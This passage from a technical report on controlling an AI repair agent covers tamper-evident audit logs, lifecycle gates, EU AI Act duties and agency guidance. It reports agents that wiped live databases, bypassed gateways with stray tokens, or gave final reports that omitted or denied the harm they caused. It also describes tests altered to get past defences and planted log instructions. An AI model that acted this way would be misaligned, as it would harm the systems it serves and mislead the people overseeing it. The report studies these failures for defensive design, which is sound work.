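| i | Original record | Original h_i | h_i recomputed after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Repair agent reads the checkout logs | 4d1a… | 4d1a… |
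| 2 | Repair agent rolls checkout back to 411 | b87e… | 02f9… |
| 3 | Repair agent closes the alert | 6c30… | e5d4… |

If the editor changes only the record, it no longer matches the stored hash b87e…, and a simple program will find the mismatch. A more careful editor would also replace the second and third hashes. The chain would then be consistent again, and the only sign of the edit would be that the chain ends in e5d4… instead of 6c30…. Deleting the third record also leaves a valid chain of two. Detecting these changes therefore depends on someone keeping a copy of the latest hash where the editor can't change it.

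### Merkle trees and outside copies

Checking a single entry in a hash chain is awkward. An auditor who holds only the final hash needs all the later records to check an early one, because every later link has to be recomputed. This is slow with a million entries, and it exposes records the auditor may have no right to see.

A Merkle tree avoids both problems by combining hashes in pairs. For four records, it works like this:

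1. Hash each record, giving a, b, c and d.
2. Combine the pairs: e = H(a, b) and f = H(c, d).
3. Combine those: root = H(e, f).

To prove that the second record is in the log, the shop gives the auditor that record and the hashes a and f, but not the other three records. The auditor hashes the record to get b, computes e from a and b, and then computes the root from e and f. If the result matches the saved root, the record is in the log unchanged.

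Each doubling of the log adds one hash to the proof, so a log of a million entries (about 2²⁰) needs about 20 hashes, or 640 bytes at 32 bytes each. A similar proof shows that today's tree contains all of yesterday's entries in the same order, with new entries only at the end. Sigstore's public log uses this kind of tree.

The auditor's copy of the root must be outside the operator's control, because administrators who manage both the log and the saved roots can rewrite both. Signing the root doesn't help if they also hold the signing key. The shop could send each new root to an outside auditor, to a storage account that its own administrators can't alter, or to a public log. Publishing a root reveals nothing useful about the records beneath it.

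If the shop sends a root only once an hour, an intruder who takes over the log at 2:50 can rewrite everything logged since the 2:00 root without detection. A dishonest operator could also give different roots to different auditors, so the auditors need to compare their copies from time to time.

### Actions that nobody recorded

None of these methods can show that every action was recorded. If the repair agent uses a forgotten token to bypass the gateway, the gateway won't log the action, and every hash will still match even though the log is incomplete. A component can also write a false entry, which the chain will protect as well as a true one.

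Logging software can lose entries too. AgentTrace is designed so that a logging failure never blocks the agent, which is sensible for debugging because a full disk shouldn't stop someone's work. For changes to production, the gateway can instead write an entry before it forwards the request, refuse the request if the write fails, and add the result afterwards. If the gateway crashes in between, an entry with no result remains, so an engineer knows to check what happened. However, a fault in the log would stop the repair agent from making changes, possibly during an outage it is there to fix.

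The shop can find many missing entries by comparing the changes in the gateway's log with those that the target systems recorded under the agent's credentials.

- Changes in T but not in L took another route, as the call with the forgotten token would if the token belonged to the agent.
- Changes in L but not in T failed, are still waiting to run, or are missing from the target's log.

This comparison misses an action if the target system keeps no log, or if the action was made with a credential that nobody associates with the agent. The comparison should therefore cover all changes to important systems, whoever appears to have made them.

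A complete log depends on Anderson's requirement that the reference monitor run on every access. A gateway can record every change only if every change has to pass through it. Blocking other network routes and removing stray credentials therefore does more to make the log complete than any cryptography.

### Secrets, storage and unread entries

Detailed logs can create security risks. AgentTrace records the headers of web requests, which often contain access tokens. Anyone who can read the log may be able to use those tokens, including the repair agent, which reads logs as part of its job. Logging can therefore expand what the agent is able to access, so the gateway should remove credentials before writing to the log. Logged text can also contain instructions planted for the next agent that reads it.

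Prompts and tool results often contain customers' names, addresses and messages. OpenTelemetry leaves this content out by default and warns that it is likely to include personal data. TrueFoundry's gateway has an option to remove its own input and output fields from exported traces while keeping figures such as timings. Leaving out content protects privacy, but it would also prevent the rerun with the planted log line, because the line would not be in the record.

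The shop could keep the audit record for years and store the sensitive text separately for a few weeks, linked by a hash in the audit record. It could then delete a customer's data on request without breaking the chain. A plain hash of something short, such as a phone number, isn't safe, because anyone can hash every possible number and look for a match. Adding a long random value before hashing prevents this, as long as the shop stores the value with the text and deletes both together.

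Storage grows faster than one might expect, because the agent's program sends the accumulated text to the model again at every step. If each of n steps adds s kilobytes, storing the whole input every time takes

s × n(n + 1) / 2

kilobytes. With 30 steps of 4 kilobytes each, that is 1,860 kilobytes for one incident. Storing each new piece once takes 120. Thirty audit records of 2 kilobytes would add only 60, so cost is a reason to trim the stored text but a poor reason to drop audit records.

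Companies also delete old traces to save money, and may use an agent to do it. One of the IBM agents recommends which traces to keep and asks the user before it applies a sampling policy. An agent with that job could remove evidence about its own runs, so it should not have permission to delete audit records.

The other problem is that the records may go unread. Cruz points out in *AI Runtime Infrastructure* (2026) that they are for inspection after the event. TinyFish cites research in which governance through dashboards alone prevented only 27.1% of violations. Even a deliberate search can miss cases. Anthropic's first review of its cybersecurity tests overlooked one from January.

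The shop can have a program read every record and alert an engineer to refused requests, changes without a matching approval, differences between L and T, and edits to the policy. An engineer could also read the records of a few randomly chosen incidents each month, which might reveal problems the alerts don't cover.

### When the EU's record-keeping duty applies

Article 12 of the EU's AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to be able to record events automatically throughout their lifetime, but it doesn't require hash chains or any other particular protection against editing. Providers, who develop a system or have it developed and sell it under their own name, must generally keep those logs for at least six months. The same minimum applies to deployers, the organisations that use the system, for logs under their control. Anthropic found its January case only after the incidents of July,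 so six months may be too short for some investigations.

The duty would probably not cover the online shop's repair agent, because keeping a shop's website running is not among the eight high-risk areas listed in Annex III of the Act. Those areas include employment, education and critical infrastructure. The infrastructure entry covers safety components used in managing electricity and water supply, road traffic and critical digital infrastructure. A similar agent at a power company or large cloud provider could therefore fall under the duty if it counts as a safety component, which depends on what it protects and not on whether it uses a language model.

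A company can also come under the Act by changing how it uses an agent. If the shop began using the repair agent to rate its engineers' performance, that use would fall in the Act's employment area. According to Mills (2026), in *EU AI Act Gives Deployers 16-Month Compliance Reprieve*, a deployer that puts somebody else's system to a high-risk use takes on the provider's obligations. The shop would then be responsible for making sure the system can keep logs, as well as for keeping them.

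These obligations are not yet in force. *EU AI Act Deadlines Extended to December 2027* (Mills, 2026) reports that Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 moved the start date of the high-risk rules for Annex III from August 2, 2026 to December 2, 2027. The date for AI that is part of regulated products, such as machinery, is now in August 2028. This is consistent with *AI Act* (European Parliament Research, 2025, updated October 2026), which gives 2028 as the year the Act is expected to take full effect.

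The European Parliament adopted the package of changes in June. *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, by the legal scholar Raposo (2026), calls the changes more cosmetic than real because they mostly give companies more time and leave the heavy requirements for high-risk systems in place. A power company that expects its agent to count as high-risk therefore has another year to build the logging, but little reason to expect lighter requirements after that.

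## How the controls work together from deployment to retirement

No single control keeps the repair agent within its authority. The controls can also stop fitting the agent, because the shop will change the agent's model, skills and permissions over the years. The shop therefore has to set conditions for moving the agent from each stage of its life to the next.

### The repair agent from registration to retirement

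| Stage | What the shop checks | What blocks the next stage |
|---|---|---|
| Registration | Named owner, stated purpose, separate identity | No owner, or an identity that another program shares |
| Testing | Proposals on past incidents, with read-only access | A harmful proposal, or too few runs |
| Admission of skills | Signature, stored hash, and a full reading by a second person | An unexplained network call, or no owner |
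| First permissions | Restarts and rollbacks of checkout, each with approval | Attempts to exceed the policy, or a backup that won't restore |
| Wider permissions | Rejected, reversed and harmful actions so far | Harm, or too few cases to judge |
| New model or skill | The original tests again | A worse or missing result |
| Incident | The cause, and whether the fix removes it | A fix that fails in staging |
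| Retirement | Whether old credentials and triggers still work | Any request that a system still accepts |

A register of agents limits them only if the authorisation server refuses tokens to any agent not listed in it. TechInformed cites a Cloud Security Alliance survey, commissioned by Token Security, in which 82% of enterprises had unknown AI agents on their systems. The shop's register should name a person as each agent's owner. If that person leaves, the agent should drop to read-only access until somebody else takes it over.

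The agent then works through past incidents without being able to change anything. *AI in SRE*, by Papapanagiotou, Malesevic and colleagues, describes tests like this that Google runs every night. An answer passes only if it exactly matches the expert-verified fix, including the program and its version, so "roll back" alone would fail. Google also requires every system that agents use to offer a dry run, which predicts the effect of a change without making it.

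A good score on past incidents doesn't show how the agent handles a trap. In *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026) used AI agents to rebuild 96 reported incidents as 108 offline tests. Nearly all the tests had a control version, designed to be the same except for the reported cause. In the test based on Replit's database deletion, the agent must fix a bug in a project whose software tests use the live database, and running those tests wipes it. In the control version, the software tests use a temporary database. Models wiped the live data in about half the runs of the original version and in none of the 15 control runs. Across all the tests, five models caused harm in 18% to 33% of runs with the reported cause present, and in at most 1% without it.

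The shop could build similar tests from its own near misses, but a few clean runs are only weak evidence of safety. After 15 runs without harm, the true rate of harm could still plausibly be as high as 20%, and after 30 runs, 11%. Lowering that limit to 1% takes about 380 clean runs.

*How to Keep the AI Agent Skills Inventory Honest* (Trent, 2026) recommends a table of each skill's owner, tools, data access, source, hash and last review date. A skill's author must not be its reviewer, and the team removes any skill that loses its owner.

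Google grades an agent's autonomy from L0, where people do everything, to L4, where the agent handles whole incidents. At L2, the agent carries out a change after a person approves it, and at L3, it acts alone in well-defined cases. The repair agent could start at L2 with one service, which fits the advice in Microsoft's *Try Azure SRE Agent with no always-on charges* (2026) to start with one service and one measurable problem.

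Moving to L3 removes the person who could refuse an action, so this step needs the most evidence. Months of approvals are weak evidence because people approve nearly everything. The shop would learn more from how often the agent's proposal matched an engineer's independent diagnosis, and how often someone later had to reverse an approved action. It can also move one kind of action to L3 at a time. Restarts might move to L3 while rollbacks stay at L2 because, as Google Cloud points out, a rollback that is generally safe may be unsafe in some circumstances.

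A new model makes much of this evidence out of date. Wang and colleagues reran their tests on a sixth model, Claude Sonnet 5.5, which caused harm in 12% of incident runs, compared with 15% to 35% for the other five models on the same 63 tests. In another 30 tests, the provider's safety filter returned empty replies, so the results don't show what the model would have done. The shop shouldn't count empty replies as passes. A full rerun costs between $0.54 and $47 per model, so price is no reason to skip it. The program that starts the agent can enforce retesting by accepting only tested combinations of model version and skill hashes.

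After an incident, the shop suspends the agent's permission to make changes, preserves the records and tries to reproduce the failure in staging, with and without the suspected cause. It can't rely on the agent's report. Gemini 3.5 Flash's final message omitted or denied the harm in 77 of its 136 harmful runs. Meanwhile, engineers need another way to repair services, and Malesevic and Heiser's *AI in SRE* lists backup options and plans for AI failures among Google's requirements.

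After an incident, a new rule may prevent a repeat. In *AIR* (2026), rules learned from earlier failures cut a coding agent's incidents from 54 to 6 and then to none over three rounds. The tasks resembled one another, so the result may not extend to new kinds of failure.

Retirement is easy to leave half done, because much of what starts an agent is outside its program. According to AWS's *What's new*, for example, customers have since September been able to start custom agents through events in connected systems as well as on a schedule. The shop can retire the repair agent in five steps:

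1. Disable every alert, schedule and outside event that starts it.
2. Revoke its identity and all tokens derived from it, including those of sub-agents.
3. Search the audit records for keys, accounts and scheduled jobs that it created, and delete them or give them a new owner.
4. Delete its memory and any skills that no other agent uses, but keep the audit records.
5. Try the old credentials and triggers, and confirm that every system refuses them.

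The shop should not give the old name to a new agent, because the new agent would inherit permissions from any overlooked rule that mentions the name.

### Five premises for an enforceable boundary

Together, the controls support an argument that the boundary will hold whatever text the model produces:

1. Every route by which the agent can affect production passes through an enforcement point.
2. Each request carries an identity that belongs to this agent alone, so the enforcement point applies the right rules.
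3. The owner intends everything that those rules allow, including side effects.
4. The agent cannot change the rules, the enforcement points or the records.
5. If any of this stops being true, someone notices and can stop the agent before it does serious harm.

Premises 1 to 4 are enough to conclude that reachable authority stays within intended authority, R ⊆ I. To act outside I, the agent would need an unchecked route, a check against the wrong rules, a rule that is too broad, or a way to alter the check. Premise 5 is there because nobody can be certain of the first four. If each had an independent 95% chance of being true, the chance that all four were true would be only 81%.

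Premise 3 is the hardest to satisfy because rules can't fully express when a permitted rollback is the right choice. The shop can realistically aim to permit only actions it could survive.

Signed skills matter because the rules that limit an agent's actions still permit some harmful ones, and an altered skill can lead the agent to choose one of them.

### Removing one control at a time

Each row of the table removes one control from the repair agent and assumes that the others work.

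| Control removed | Failure that follows | What still limits the damage |
|---|---|---|
| Separate identity | The agent uses Dana's credential, so the gateway has to allow everything Dana may do | Approval by a second person |
| Narrow permissions | A planted log line gets the agent to delete the customer database | Backups that the agent can't reach |
| Approval | The agent rolls back a healthy release after a false diagnosis | Changing one server first |
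| Undo | Dana approves dropping a column by mistake, and the data is gone | Very little |
| Isolation | A script finds a colleague's token and calls the cloud provider directly | The limits on that token |
| Signed skills | Someone deletes the instruction to call an engineer from the rollback skill | The deployment system's own check of the database layout |
| Audit records | Planted text triggers a restart every night, and nobody can trace the lost purchases to it | A limit on restarts |
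| Revocation | An engineer spots an attack, but the agent's token works until morning | Narrow permissions |

Losing isolation is worse than losing signed skills because it can defeat several other controls at once. A script that calls the cloud provider with a stolen token bypasses the gateway's policy, approval step and log. The shop could lose its signed skills for a week and, with some luck, suffer nothing worse than a few bad rollbacks.

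A control can also fail because it checks the wrong thing. Wang and colleagues tested a tool that changed after the user had approved it. When the system tied the approval to the tool's name, harm followed in 15 of 16 runs. When it tied the approval to a hash of the tool's description and compared the hash at every call, harm followed in none of 16 runs.

### Weak points that several controls share

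If one administrator at the shop can edit the gateway's policy, use the skill-signing key and delete audit records, all three controls depend on that administrator's password. An attacker who takes over the account can permit a new action, sign a skill with instructions to perform it, and erase the evidence.

If two independent controls each miss 10% of attacks, together they miss 1%. A 2% chance that one stolen account disables both would raise the total to about 3%, most of it from the shared account. Adding another control under the same account could not bring the total below 2%.

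The authorisation server is a similar weak point because every service trusts the identities it issues. The cloud account's top-level administrator, who can usually override the other permissions, and the system that installs new versions of the gateway are also weak points. An agent that maintains other agents may be another. AbdulAziz (2026), in *How we build and use Azure SRE Agent with agentic workflows*, writes that Microsoft uses an instance of Azure SRE Agent to maintain the product itself, but doesn't describe that instance's permissions. If the instance could loosen the limits on its own actions, premise 4 would be false.

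The shop can require two people for any policy change, keep the signing key with someone who doesn't run the gateway, and send copies of the log's latest hash to an outside party. With only three engineers, it may not be able to separate all these jobs. If so, the outside copy is probably the best place to start, because it takes little work and even a dishonest administrator can't alter it.

### What six cyber agencies advise

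The Australian Signals Directorate's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* is joint guidance for governments, operators of critical infrastructure and industry. The US agencies CISA and NSA and the national cyber security centres of Canada, New Zealand and the UK co-wrote it, and CISA (2026) announced it on May 1. It sorts the risks into five groups, each with an invented scenario:

- *Privilege.* A purchasing agent has broad access to finance, email and contracts. An attacker takes over a minor tool in its workflow, then changes contracts and approves payments under the agent's trusted identity.
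- *Design and configuration.* A support agent checks permissions only at startup. An attacker who controls one of its components exploits the old approvals and moves on to the agents that handle refunds.
- *Behaviour.* An insider asks a software-update agent to install a patch and also "clean up the firewall logs". The agent deletes them because its permissions allow it.
- *Structure.* Linked agents keep handing tasks to one another until resources run short, then accept one another's false outputs and pick a malicious tool.
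- *Accountability.* Several agents contribute to a wrong payment, and scattered logs make it hard to tell which of them caused it.

Each agent should have its own keys or certificates, and systems should refuse any agent that isn't in a trusted registry. Agents should get only the privileges they need, with temporary credentials for high-impact actions, and must not change their own privileges. Operators should put high-risk agents in separate domains with no write access to logs, and allow only approved versions of tools. Monitoring should cover the agent's internal steps as well as its inputs and outputs, and several independent systems should check the agent's reports. People, not the agent, should decide which actions need approval.

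The guidance also recommends "do-not-do" rules, a clear order of priority among instructions, and a second agent that checks new tasks. It lists these alongside permissions and API-level policies without ranking them by whether they are enforced. A company could adopt only the easier items and leave its agent with the same access as before.

The text is inconsistent about how far to trust agents. Its introduction says organisations should "only use agentic AI for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks", but its conclusion recommends "beginning with" such tasks, and another passage describes a gradual increase in access and autonomy. In July, after OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face, Australian Signals Directorate (2026) repeated the milder advice to start with lower-risk uses and allow more autonomy as assurance improves.

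Under the strict wording, the repair agent could read logs and draft a diagnosis, but probably not restart a checkout service that customers are using. Under the milder wording, it could restart the service with approval, because the agencies list system resets among the actions that a person should review.

### Low-risk tasks or supervised production use

The argument for the strict version is that agent failures are hard to predict. The agencies argue that evaluation methods and standards are immature, that agents may behave differently under test, and that combined risks become harder to contain as agents gain authority. The incident record supports them. Of the 72 incidents with real-world harm that Wang and colleagues collected, 62 involved no attacker. In these, the agent did what its task required and missed an ordinary hazard, such as a test suite connected to the live database. A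 company can't list every such hazard in advance, but it can keep agents away from systems where one would be disastrous.

Operators reply that caution has a drawback too, because outages last longer when people have to diagnose them by hand. In its August post, Microsoft says Azure SRE Agent has processed more than 1.5 million incidents on over 3,000 internal services, with "up to 50%" resolved without people, though that figure may describe only the best services. AbdulAziz reports that one product group cut its time to mitigate incidents to three minutes, from an average of 40.5 hours with people alone. A gap that large suggests the two figures may cover different kinds of incident.

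AWS reports that at nine Amazon Ads teams, investigation time fell by 58% and average time to resolution improved by 33%, while the number of incidents stayed stable. The stable incident count is mildly reassuring, but the agent mainly looked for causes, and the teams were only beginning to experiment with automatic fixes.

Papapanagiotou and colleagues at Google make a better argument, which doesn't depend on trusting the model. They want production tools that can't take down production, whoever calls them. For example, to take a data-centre cell out of service, an agent has to go through a separate control system that checks spare capacity and enforces global rate limits. This is less risky than running the same command in a raw script.

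This narrows the disagreement, because whether a task is low-risk depends partly on the controls around it. Restarting one of 20 checkout servers through such a system might satisfy even the strict wording. Dropping a database column would not, and neither Google's argument nor Microsoft's figures justify letting an agent do it alone. Supervised use seems reasonable for the actions in between if the shop can undo them, but the operators' figures measure speed and volume, not how often their agents caused harm.

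### Incident rates with and without the controls

No published study appears to measure how often comparable agents cause incidents in production with and without these controls, although several sources give figures that resemble such a comparison.

The most quoted figures come from Teleport (2026), an identity software vendor that commissioned interviews with 205 security and infrastructure leaders. Organisations with over-privileged AI reported a 76% incident rate, compared with 17% for those that limited AI to what the task needed. Infosecurity Magazine's *Over-Privileged AI Drives 4.5 Times Higher Incident Rates* also reports a smaller gap for passwords and other permanent credentials, with incident rates of 67% for organisations that relied on them heavily and 47% for those that relied on them lightly. The survey's overall incident figure includes strongly suspected cases. Cause and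 effect may also run the other way, because a leader whose company has just had an incident is more likely to call the AI's access excessive. The direction of the result is believable, but the size of the gap doesn't measure how much least privilege reduces incidents.

Incident collections can't fill the gap either. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) catalogued 487 public reports, 390 of which had no information on how controls performed. Controls that work rarely make the news, and nobody knows how many agents ran without trouble. In one subset, real harm occurred in 8% of records about agents that needed approval and 54% of those about fully autonomous ones. Kumar and colleagues warn against reading this as an effect of approval, because most of the approval records describe researchers' demonstrations or reported vulnerabilities, which seldom involve a real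 victim. *Agent Safety Should Be a Runtime Contract* (2026) classed 40 of 52 incidents, in hindsight, as fully preventable by controls outside the model.

Wang and colleagues come closest. They ran about half of their tests with defences taken from the incident reports or the vendors' fixes, then altered some tests to get around those defences. The table combines their results for the five models.

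| Defence | Harmful runs | Harmful runs after the test was altered |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions, labels or a reviewing model | 26 of 198 (13%) | 6 of 15 (40%) |
| Checks on tool calls, such as allowlists and spending caps | 26 of 730 (4%) | 98 of 352 (28%) |
| Tracking where data came from | 0 of 141 | 3 of 62 (5%) |
| Confirmation by a simulated user | 0 of 135 | Not tested |

Enforced checks did better than instructions, but many checked only the form of an action, so the same action in a different form got through. Confirmation looks perfect because the simulated user approved only what the task had asked for, and real reviewers are far less careful. With GPT-5.6-luna, agents also finished a smaller share of tasks under confirmation (7 of 27) than without any defence (94 of 234). The tests simulated selected incidents, so the rates don't carry over to production.

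A large operator could get much better evidence by randomly assigning suitable alerts to either a supervised agent or engineers alone. It would record the number and severity of harmful changes and the length of each outage. To test a new control, it could introduce it to its teams in random order and compare the teams that have it with those still waiting.

If engineers cause harm in one incident in 1,000, such a trial would need about 23,500 incidents in each group to detect a doubled rate by the usual statistical standards. The online shop will never have that many, but Microsoft already does. If supervised agents caused no more harm than engineers and shortened outages, keeping them away from such work would be hard to defend. If they caused more serious harm even with the controls working, the agencies' strict wording would be right for now. Neither result would be much evidence about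 disasters that happen once in a million changes, so irreversible actions would still need a stricter rule.
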